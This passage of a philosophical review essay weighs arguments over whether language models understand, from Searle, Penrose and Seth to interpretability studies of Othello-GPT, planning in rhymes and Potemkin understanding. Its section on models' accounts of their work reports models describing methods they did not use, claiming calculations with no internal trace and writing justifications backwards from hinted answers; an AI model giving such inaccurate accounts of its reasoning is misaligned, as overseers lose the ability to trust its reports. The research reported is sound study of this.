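Searle accepts that Martians might understand things with brains that aren't made of neurons, and he compares this to the question of whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesise. A chemist can test for photosynthesis by looking for sugar, but Searle never says what the brain's special causal powers are or how anyone could check an unfamiliar machine for them. He rejects the obvious test, which is whether the machine can do what people who understand can do.

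Functionalists object to the comparison with a storm. A simulated storm makes nothing wet because it contains no water, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add, and a program that beats someone at chess has really won. Whether a simulation of something is also a real instance of it depends on whether the thing is defined by its material or by what it does. Searle classes understanding with milk, which is defined by its material, while functionalists class it with addition, and the storm example doesn't settle which of them is right.

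In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who links consciousness to life, writes that "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." But he concedes to functionalists that an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, because intelligence is broadly about doing things. The same reasoning applies to understanding if understanding is an ability, but if it has to be felt, Searle's comparison regains its force.

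Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, sides with Searle. He argues that a computing machine can't understand anything, and that this explains why AI systems make mistakes. As evidence, he cites the lack of progress in getting machines to carry knowledge from one field to another. That evidence is much weaker now that a single model can write verse, software and proofs. Mistakes aren't good evidence for so general a claim either, because people who understand a subject also make them.

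### Simulating a brain neuron by neuron

In the brain simulator reply, some of Searle's critics asked him to imagine a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is following a story. They said that if a machine running this program doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see why the speaker does.

Searle thought this an odd argument for believers in AI to make, since they had supposed that one could explain the mind without studying the brain. In his reply, he replaces the computer with a man operating a system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse. The man follows instructions about which valves to open, and when he has opened the right ones, an answer in Chinese comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the two together don't either. In his view, the simulation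 copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's ability to produce mental states.

As in the original room, the man's ignorance proves little. He does the job that charged particles do in a real brain, and those particles don't know Chinese even when the brain does. The rest of the argument is the feeling that plumbing couldn't understand anything. The physicist Roger Penrose relies on a similar feeling about a version in which the people of India carry out the program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds it very implausible that some disembodied understanding would arise from their work. It does seem implausible, but so does the idea that a kilogram and a half of wet tissue could understand a story, which human brains do.

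Functionalists have a more careful argument for the same conclusion. Suppose surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Her behavior would stay the same throughout. It is hard to believe that her mind would vanish when one particular neuron was replaced, or fade gradually while she behaved as before, so it seems that silicon can support a mind.

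Seth reports two kinds of objection. The philosopher Ned Block says the argument assumes its conclusion, because if the material matters, her experience would change during the surgery whether or not she noticed. Others doubt that such parts are possible. Rosa Cao points to nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal and which drifts freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some firing also seems to protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which makes it hard to separate the cell's signalling from its upkeep.

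Cao's objection is a good one against anyone who treats replacing neurons as routine engineering. It is weaker as an argument about understanding, because a part could differ from the neuron it replaces and still preserve everything needed to follow a story. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail such a part could leave out.

If the brain simulator reply succeeds, it shows only that some possible program understands Chinese. A language model isn't that program, because it doesn't simulate anyone's neurons. To argue that a language model understands, a functionalist has to say which features of the brain's organisation matter and then show that the model has them.

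### Life as the missing ingredient

Seth doubts functionalism and also defends biological naturalism, by which he means the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Living cells constantly rebuild their own parts and maintain the boundary between themselves and their surroundings. A car factory makes cars but not itself, and a computer doesn't make itself either.

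Seth's positive case starts from the theory that the brain perceives by prediction, guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the guess when the signals don't fit. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts these mainly to control the body's state, such as by keeping blood pressure within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions are how this regulation feels, and that all conscious experience grows out of the process of staying alive.

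A language model also makes predictions, but its predictions don't keep it in existence. Prediction alone therefore doesn't make a model like a brain in the respect that matters to Seth.

Seth made the case again in October 2026 with Block and Tononi, two prominent theorists of consciousness. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, they argue from neuroscience that intelligence alone isn't enough for subjective experience, and conclude that researchers should assume by default that AI is not conscious.

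The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) objects in *Unconscious by default* that they count anything a system does as intelligence. Any ability that a psychologist could measure then becomes more evidence of intelligence, however closely it resembles what goes with consciousness in people, and no experiment could ever be evidence that a machine is conscious. He and the philosopher Nick Shea also find it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness might depend on overlooked biology while planning and imagination don't. Fleming and Shea regard both as open to investigation.

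Fleming's second point matters more for understanding. If seeing how one thing depends on another required living cells, a system without them should do badly at tasks that need it, and researchers could look for those failures. Seth himself raises the possibility that some forms of intelligence cannot be simulated. This would make biological naturalism about understanding testable, but also risky to hold while models keep getting better at planning and proof.

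### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematics shows that minds aren't computers, and Penrose has developed the argument since 1989. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules that a computer could apply to derive theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

Kurt Gödel showed how to build, for any such system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence $G_F$ that is true exactly when $F$ doesn't prove it:

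$$G_F\leftrightarrow\neg\,\mathrm{Prov}_F(G_F)$$

If $F$ did prove $G_F$, one could turn that proof into another, also within $F$, that $G_F$ is false, and $F$ would be inconsistent. So a consistent $F$ never proves $G_F$, which means that $G_F$ is true. Lucas and Penrose apply this to people roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to some formal system $F$, so that she can establish exactly what $F$ proves.
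2. Her reasoning is consistent, so $F$ is consistent.
3. By following Gödel's argument, she can see that $G_F$ is true.
4. But $F$ doesn't prove $G_F$.
5. So she can establish something that $F$ can't, which contradicts the supposition.
6. The same goes for any other system, so no formal system is equivalent to her reasoning.

The problem is in step 3. Gödel's argument shows her only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G_F$ is true, and $F$ can prove that too. To go further than $F$ and conclude that $G_F$ is true, she has to know that $F$ is consistent. If $F$ describes her own reasoning, she has to know that her own reasoning is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas published. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which would then be false. So if her reasoning contains a hidden contradiction, her confidence in $G_F$ is misplaced.

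Very good mathematicians have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system meant to put arithmetic on secure foundations, and the second volume was at the printer's in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in the system. Penrose answers that mathematicians correct such errors, and that what they accept after careful reflection is sound. He may be right, but his argument also requires a mathematician to recognise that $F$ is equivalent to her own reasoning. Such a system would presumably be enormous, and she might not recognise it. In that case, trusting her own judgement would give her no reason to trust $F$.

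The argument also doesn't identify any mathematics that people can do and computers can't. When somebody finds the Gödel sentence of a particular system, a programmer can add that sentence as a new axiom. The enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, and so does each later one, but people can't repeat the process forever either. Turing made the related point in a 1947 lecture that nobody should expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent. A language model's underlying arithmetic follows fixed rules, but its statements about mathematics are sometimes wrong, as people's are.

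So if understanding is an ability, the Lucas–Penrose argument gives no reason to rank people above models. The argument would matter if, as Penrose believes, understanding a proof is a conscious insight that no computation can produce. But he needs the argument to establish that view, and it fails to do so because of the objection to step 3.

### Waterfalls and recipes

In *Algorithmic Creativity*, Harnad gives a less exotic reason why a brain might not be a computer. He accepts that the brain is a causal system of some sort and that some of what it does, such as reasoning, is partly algorithmic, but he says it is also a dynamical system, with properties like heat and liquidity. Differential equations describe how such a system changes, as they describe a waterfall. Harnad also says the formula for solving quadratic equations is a recipe anyone can follow without being creative, though the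 person who discovered it was creative.

Strictly speaking, a computer is also a dynamical system. Its chips get hot, and currents flow through them. But engineers work hard to keep these physical details from affecting the answer, so the same program gives the same result on a warm day and a cold one. Brains were under no evolutionary pressure to separate their processing from their physical state in this way.

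Seth gives an example of how selection can make circuits depend on physical details of their hardware. A researcher called Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to design circuits on a reconfigurable chip. Some of the successful circuits depended on where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Thompson tried to remove the temperature dependence by evolving circuits in fridges. If selection produced such dependencies on a silicon chip within one research project, it has probably produced a great many in nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years.

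So Harnad is very likely right that the brain isn't only an algorithm. But a digital computer can approximate continuous processes, and the approximation doesn't have to be perfect. Neurons are noisy, so nothing a person does reliably can depend on the twentieth decimal place of a voltage. A simulation accurate to within the noise should preserve the person's reliable abilities, even if it required far too much computation to run in practice.

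If understanding is an ability or an internal model of the subject, brain dynamics don't matter unless they do something a computer can't approximate well enough. They matter more if understanding has to be felt, as Harnad seems to think. He also wrote that people tire of art once they detect something mechanical in it, as his cat tires of shop-bought toys. That claim is about what people enjoy rather than what the author understands, since a poem could bore its readers even if its author understood every word.

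### Whether understanding has to be felt

Galen Strawson compared two men listening to the news in French. Jacques speaks only French and Jack speaks only English. They hear the same sounds but have very different experiences. This difference in experience may seem to be the difference in understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad appears to link understanding to felt experience, which on his view requires sensory contact with the world.

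Unlike Jack, Jacques can also say who resigned and why the markets fell. Strawson's example can't show whether the experience or this ability makes it true that Jacques understands, because he has both and Jack has neither.

The writer Andy Masley (2026) argues in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. He uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is only the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Where understanding does depend on consciousness, he says, it depends on the access kind, which current models can have. He neither assumes nor argues that models have experiences.

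He blames the opposite view on what he calls folk Cartesianism. In an earlier post, *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, he lists its main intuitions, including that a unified self floats above our mental processes and observes them. Someone who pictures the mind this way will think that understanding requires this observer.

Ordinary life gives some support to the view that understanding does not require consciousness. A woman who understands calculus still understands it during dreamless sleep. The mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that the solution to a problem came to him while he was stepping onto an omnibus and talking about something else, so much of the thinking must have happened without his noticing. But someone who thinks understanding does require consciousness can reply that the sleeping woman understands calculus only because she can wake up and consciously follow a proof, and that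 Poincaré checked his idea when he got home. Both cases also involve people who have been conscious, so they don't show that a creature that has never been conscious could understand something.

Masley also points out that people say a forklift lifts things, although lifting was once something only people and animals did. The example shows that a word can be extended to machines without confusion, but not that "understand" is such a word. Lifting is defined entirely by whether the load goes up, while understanding may depend on more than outward results.

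His point about what people infer is stronger. Those who say that AI can't really think often conclude that it will never discover anything new or apply a line of reasoning to an unfamiliar case. If they mean that a model has no experience of understanding, the conclusion doesn't follow unless experience contributes something that nothing else can. It might, since Fleming notes that studies of conscious and unconscious processing in people have linked consciousness with abilities such as monitoring one's own thoughts. If those abilities require experience, a model that has them is evidence against the sceptic. If they don't, the sceptic may be right that the model feels nothing but wrong about what it will be able to do.

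People who require experience for understanding can therefore keep their view whatever models achieve, but they have to stop using it to predict failures.

### Rewinding and rerunning

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that language models differ from people, regardless of ability, because someone can save a model's state, rewind it and run it again to get the same poem or a thousand others. Nobody can do this to a person, and Aaronson has speculated that quantum mechanics, which forbids making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, might rule out copying a brain exactly enough to duplicate the person.

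Taylor Belrose, who used to study the internal workings of AI systems, uses this difference to argue in *AIs are not people* (2026) that AI can never be conscious or have moral status, because it is software that anyone can copy, reset and repeat. Belrose writes that living things, which learn and forget irreversibly, "flow like rivers, while computers tick like clocks".

The difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should affect understanding. If somebody invented a machine tomorrow that could restore a person to her state last Tuesday, the invention wouldn't change whether she understood calculus that day. If aliens turned out to have been secretly saving copies of everyone for centuries, no one would conclude that Gödel hadn't understood logic. It would be just as strange to conclude that people had never been conscious, so Belrose needs a further argument that irreversibility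 is what makes experience possible.

Copying is much more likely to affect value. A reader who likes GPT-4's couplet can get fifty more by pressing a button, and may stop caring much about any of them. A poet who spends a winter on one poem gives up others she could have written, and that choice is some evidence of what mattered to her. *We Aren't Just Computers* connects this with why people care about art. Hertzmann argues that we care about the art people make because we care about people, and that a tidal wave hasn't made art even if it leaves something visually striking behind.

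This could matter to creativity as well as to the price of poems, since the standard definition requires creative work to be valuable. If a poem is valuable partly because it is the only one its author could have written that winter, a model's poem lacks that part of the value. A mathematical proof doesn't lose value in this way, since it is as useful on the hundredth run as on the first, although only the first is new.

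Rewinding also has limits once a system acts on the world. A developer can restore an agent to the state it was in before it sent an email, but the email will still have been sent.

### Learning, memory, body and needs

Other differences between people and language models need no thought experiment to bring them out.

| | People | Language models | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Go on learning all their lives, from far fewer words | Learn from trillions of words, then mostly keep the same weights after release | Buckner's version of learned function, on which a state represents what it is coming to track better |
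| Memory | Build up one continuous past, imperfectly | Have their weights, the current text and any notes they can look up | Ability-based accounts, when a task is long enough |
| Body | Learn many words alongside sight, touch and movement | Learn mostly from text, with images and the results of actions added | Harnad's grounding requirement |
| Needs | Must eat, drink and keep warm | Have nothing they must do to keep existing | Accounts that require feeling, if Seth is right about where feeling comes from |

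To become fluent, a language model needs thousands of times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard, which is well under a billion. That suggests the two learn in different ways, but it doesn't settle what either ends up knowing, since a slow pupil who needs extra lessons can still grasp the subject.

After surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation, follow a joke and do crosswords. Understanding a sentence or a couplet therefore does not require forming new lasting memories. Understanding something that takes months to learn probably does, since Molaison would have had to start again every morning. Notes can partly substitute for lasting memory in a language model, but the model has to reread the right ones.

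Lacking a body matters much more for understanding frost or grief than for understanding prime numbers, so someone who denies that a model understands grief because it has no body shouldn't assume the same reason applies to its proofs.

Seth cares most about the fact that living things have needs, and this difference too seems to matter more for some things than for others. Being thirsty may be part of fully understanding the word "thirst", but being hungry doesn't help a logician follow a proof. Fleming suggests that living things may turn out to have moral status because they are frail and must constantly maintain themselves, even as machines come to share many of the functions we associate with consciousness. On that view, we could owe more to a mouse than to a language model, even if the model understands far more.

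## What tests and internal studies show about understanding

If understanding is an ability, or an internal model of a subject, researchers can test a language model for it, though no experiment is likely to settle whether the model feels anything when it writes about frost. Researchers have used three kinds of criterion for understanding, and the rhyme in a couplet can illustrate all of them.

A test of stability varies the task. A model that understands rhyme should keep rhyming when someone changes the topic or rewords the request. The model fails the test if it stops rhyming correctly after a change that wouldn't bother a person who understood rhyme.

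Many philosophers think that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another. A test of dependence therefore uses questions about what would follow if something were different. For example, if the first line ended in "night" instead of "still", the second could no longer end in "sill", because the lines must rhyme. A model fails if it gives the familiar answer even though the condition that made that answer right has changed.

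A test of mechanism examines the network itself. To pass, the model must have an internal state that keeps track of the rhyme (the information condition for representation) and must use that state to choose its words (the use condition). It fails the use condition if researchers can change the state without changing what the model writes.

A single test result rarely establishes whether a model understands. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, or how well a system does on a task, and competence, the capacity behind it. A model may pass a test because the questions were in its training text. It may also fail for reasons that have little to do with competence, as a student who knows the answer can misread the question.

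### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known test of mechanism involves Othello, a game in which players trap lines of each other's discs and turn them to their own colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without being given a board or the rules. One move can change the colour of many discs, so the list does not directly show the position. The network still learned to suggest legal moves almost every time, even after an opening that starts a quarter of the possible games and that the researchers had left out of its training.

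*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, describes what the researchers found inside the network. Li's team used probes, small separate models trained to detect a fact from a network's internal activity. Their best probes got the contents of a square wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that much simpler probes worked if they were trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", because the network represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

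A probe shows only that the information is present in the network, so both teams tested whether the network uses it by altering the internal record, for example by switching a disc from black to white. The network then suggested moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. That would be very hard to explain if it had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

Li's team also measured which squares affected each predicted move. Only the squares that made a move legal mattered in a network trained on random games, while distant squares also mattered in one trained on championship games, as they do for strong players.

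In the last few moves of a game, the network seemed to stop relying on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when the board is nearly full. Later studies, which Millière and Buckner summarise, found that the network works out the position using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer, rather than a single compact procedure. Local rules can still track a board, and much human skill may work the same way. The lack of a single procedure should matter most when the network has to use its knowledge for something new.

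*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The researchers trained networks of several designs on Othello games, gave them a few examples of a new task that depended on the board, and looked at how they handled the remaining cases. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one network to write out the whole board, the boards it got wrong often had the same legal moves as the real ones. Its original training had rewarded only finding legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues say it had recovered "enough of" the board to do that.

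### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test in physics. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had worked out that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that gives the force between two bodies from their masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F=G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. A comparison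 system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The network therefore passed the test it had trained for but failed a test of dependence. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to the way Vafa's team had presented the data. The team encoded each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens instead of as a number, so the network initially had no information that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. It learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it couldn't work out forces.

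Liu and colleagues gave a network ordinary numbers and added noise to its training examples so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, its internal states represented Newtonian forces.

So networks of this general type can learn the law. But Liu's team already knew that, in Newton's physics, a planet's next position depends only on its last two positions if the time steps are short enough. They built that knowledge into the network's design, so the discovery is partly theirs.

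A large language model differs from both networks in that it was trained on textbooks that contain Newton's law and can state it. But for language models too, accurate prediction is weak evidence of a grasp of causes. A critic who thinks that a model writes well about grief without knowing what grief depends on can cite the orbit network as a real case of accurate prediction without a grasp of causes.

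### Intermediate steps that researchers can change

Some small networks learn the principle behind their examples. Nanda and colleagues trained one to add numbers on an imaginary clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 gives 13 because 126 is one full turn and 13 more. At first the network memorised the sums in its training set and got the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began answering nearly all the unseen sums correctly.

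By examining its weights and switching off parts of it, the researchers found that it was turning each number into an angle on a circle and combining the angles with formulas such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The network didn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a circle returns to its starting point. A single circle scored neighbouring answers such as 12 and 14 nearly as high as 13, so the network ran the calculation on circles turning at five different speeds. Only the right answer scored well on all of them.

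Beckmann and Queloz count this as understanding a principle, because a short procedure replaced a long list of facts. The understanding is very narrow, since the network does nothing with a sum except output it. The change also happened only when the researchers penalised large weights.

Anthropic looked for mechanisms of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it had released to the public in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea. They traced how features in the copy affected one another, then checked their conclusions by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

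In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, as it would for a person who worked it out. However, the researchers also found a shortcut working alongside this step.

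The model also used its arithmetic in text that doesn't look like a sum. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active when the model predicted the date of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as most people have, but it uses that fact in both citations and sums, which is some evidence of stability as well as mechanism.

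### Writing towards a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

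Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. They repeated the injection with "rabbit" and "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. The intervention had an effect only at the line break.

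The planned word also shaped the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted words of comparison, which led the model to write "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, it wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit". If creating requires a goal, the internal state for "rabbit" partly functions as one, because it exists before the line does and the earlier words lead up to it.

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether their tools missed the plans in the other half or the model had made none.

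Studies from 2026 suggest that many models plan less than Claude 3.5 Haiku did here. The study most favourable to planning, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Maar and colleagues altered each model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line to push the model towards a different rhyme. One model had originally written the second line "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when pushed towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the same model to finish them. The models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have been leading towards it. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal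 in these models.

The method works best on the last word of the first line, which makes its results less conclusive. Altering a model's activity at "wing" may only change which word the model rhymes with, as if the first line had ended differently. It doesn't show that the model had already chosen an ending for the second line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to separate the two possibilities by examining the models' activity at the line break. They found that a probe could read the coming rhyme there in the largest models from three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Google's Gemma-3-27B tended to follow the new rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of attempts, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and varied widely between them. The swap had almost no effect on the others, including a Llama model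 with 70 billion weights. Those models carried information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it, and instead kept referring back to the first line's last word as they wrote.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model is planning only if one internal state causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" instead of "a" because "accountant" is coming. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, "but even large models seldom plan far ahead".

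A model that repeatedly looks back at "wing" can still write a good couplet, and so can a poet who starts a line with no idea how it will end. But given these results, nobody should assume that every rhymed poem was planned. Researchers have to check whether a particular model planned a particular line, and the answer differs between models of similar size.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

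The internal studies concern a few mechanisms in a few models. Tests of behaviour cover much more, and models have done poorly on some of them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

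The models failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to write an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. When they had to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. (The study reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.) In one case, GPT-4o clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to write in it. When asked whether its own words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't.

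The study takes its name from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. It argues that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and their definition will reveal the mistake. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person understands haikus. The same is true for a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people, and Mancoridis and colleagues found that they don't.

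That is a strong objection to crediting a model with understanding because it passed a human exam. It also weakens the inference that a model lacks understanding because it failed one. A person who explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but couldn't produce a rhyme would hardly seem to know what rhyme is. But if models go wrong in unfamiliar ways, the same failure may mean something different in a model. It might, for example, come from reading tokens instead of hearing sounds.

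The exact rates are less certain than the argument. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how often people make mistakes on the same tasks. People would probably make some, since many who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write one that scans.

The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Even among them, better reasoning had mixed effects. When the researchers asked models to write an example of a concept and later judge it, GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini almost never did. But when the models had to invent questions, answer them and mark the answers, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o.

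Some 2026 evidence suggests that a similar gap between stating something and using it persists. *ToMAS* (2026), a study of how groups of AI agents fail, cites work in which leading models could report what a partner believed but scored zero on hard tasks that required acting on it. It also cites work in which models scored above 80 per cent on questions about a shared environment but below 40 per cent on questions about what their partner knew. Someone who can report that a colleague thinks a locked door is unlocked, but doesn't bring the key, hasn't fully understood what that belief implies.

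### Familiar questions with a changed detail

The old trick question "Which is heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" becomes easier if the feathers weigh two kilograms, but a model trained on many copies of the original may still answer that the two weigh the same. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems have failed on variations of this kind. Critics take such failures as a sign that a model is matching the question to memorized text instead of working out the answer.

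The same fault appears in much harder problems. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that even strong reasoning models tend to apply a standard formula when the question states a condition that rules it out. For example, if a problem asked how fast a lake is evaporating and mentioned that it had frozen over, a model making this mistake would use the formula for open water. The strong models usually did the rest of the calculation correctly, so their weakness was in noticing which facts the method depends on. Weaker models made more random errors, such as dropped signs and wrong units.

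Recent models still fail some tests of stability and dependence. But some of them have proved new theorems, which nobody can do by recalling a familiar answer. Both findings can be true if a model grasps what depends on what in some subjects and falls back on remembered patterns in others. If so, a good result in one field is weak evidence that the model will do well in another.

People have lapses of this kind too. Many accept the argument that all flowers need water, that roses need water, and that roses are therefore flowers. They accept it because the conclusion is true, although the same reasoning would prove that cows are flowers. Psychologists call this belief bias. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which language models showed the same pattern, reasoning better when the logical answer was also believable. The models were also less confident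 on the problems that took people longest.

Another study they cite looked inside models working on such arguments. It found a general circuit that handled the logic whatever the subject, but other parts of the network, which stored facts about the world, could override it. A wrong answer about the roses therefore doesn't prove that a model has no grasp of the logic, just as it doesn't prove that about a person.

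Belief bias is one weakness that people and models share, but it doesn't excuse mistakes that people don't make, such as overlooking that the feathers now weigh twice as much. A person who has seen why the argument about roses fails may also be more careful next week, while a model usually keeps the lesson only in the conversation or in its notes.

### Whether a model's account of its work is accurate

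Several theories of creativity give weight to a maker's ability to explain how and why they made something. GPT-4 wrote a poem in couplets but described it as rhyming on alternate lines, an error anyone could find by reading the poem. Studies of a model's internal workings can also test claims that can't be checked by reading its output.

Anthropic researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out that the last digit is 5, and the model combines the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation did not match the two paths the researchers had found.

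Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to add through adjustments to its weights, which left no description it could repeat.

Written reasoning can be more accurate. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched what happened inside it, including an intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that Anthropic's researchers could find no trace of. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to produce steps that would lead to that answer. Maar and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote justifications for them. Newer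 reasoning models do this as well.

Millière and Buckner report evidence that reasoning models don't always rely on the steps they write out, as a person writing a proof normally does. The quality of these steps can have little to do with whether the final answer is right, and some models even did better after training on nonsensical steps. So the text a model writes before a poem may read like an account of its choices without having guided them.

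People also invent explanations. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that the position could have affected them. Their explanations, much like the model's, cited a reason people commonly give rather than the real cause.

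So a false account of one's own choices doesn't by itself disqualify a creator. But because such accounts can be false, a model's description of how it wrote a poem is weak evidence until someone checks it. For the couplet about the carrot, researchers know that "rabbit" was active at the line break and that removing it changed the line. They could ask the model when it chose the word and compare its answer with those findings.

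Explaining a line is also different from explaining how one came to write it. A model may be right that the word "unites" leaves readers wondering what creativity unites, even if it is wrong about its own process. Anyone can check the claim about "unites" against the poem, and it is closer to what an editor wants from a poet than an account of how the line was written.

### How much of a network researchers can explain

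All the internal findings rest on a partial view of what the model computes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic, working out what the model did with a prompt only tens of words long took a few hours of human work. These methods are far from being able to explain how a reasoning model revises a poem over several pages.

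Anthropic expected that following the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning would require a better method, and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the results. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since turned to problems where it can measure progress in current models. Nanda explained why in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

These limits make it easier to show that a model has a mechanism than to show that it lacks one. Researchers can show that a mechanism exists by finding it and changing it, as they did with the Othello board and the word "rabbit". To show that a model has no mechanism for tracking grief, for example, they would need to account for nearly everything the network does, which nobody can do for a large model. A sceptic who thinks that nothing inside the model tracks what it is writing about therefore has to rely mainly on mistakes in its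 text.

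## How original and how good the work of language models is

Some accounts of creativity are based only on the finished work, so they can be applied without looking inside a network. Applying them requires evidence of how new and how good the work is. This evidence is very different for a list of words, a poem and a proof, and some of it depends on who the judge is.

### Creativity tests

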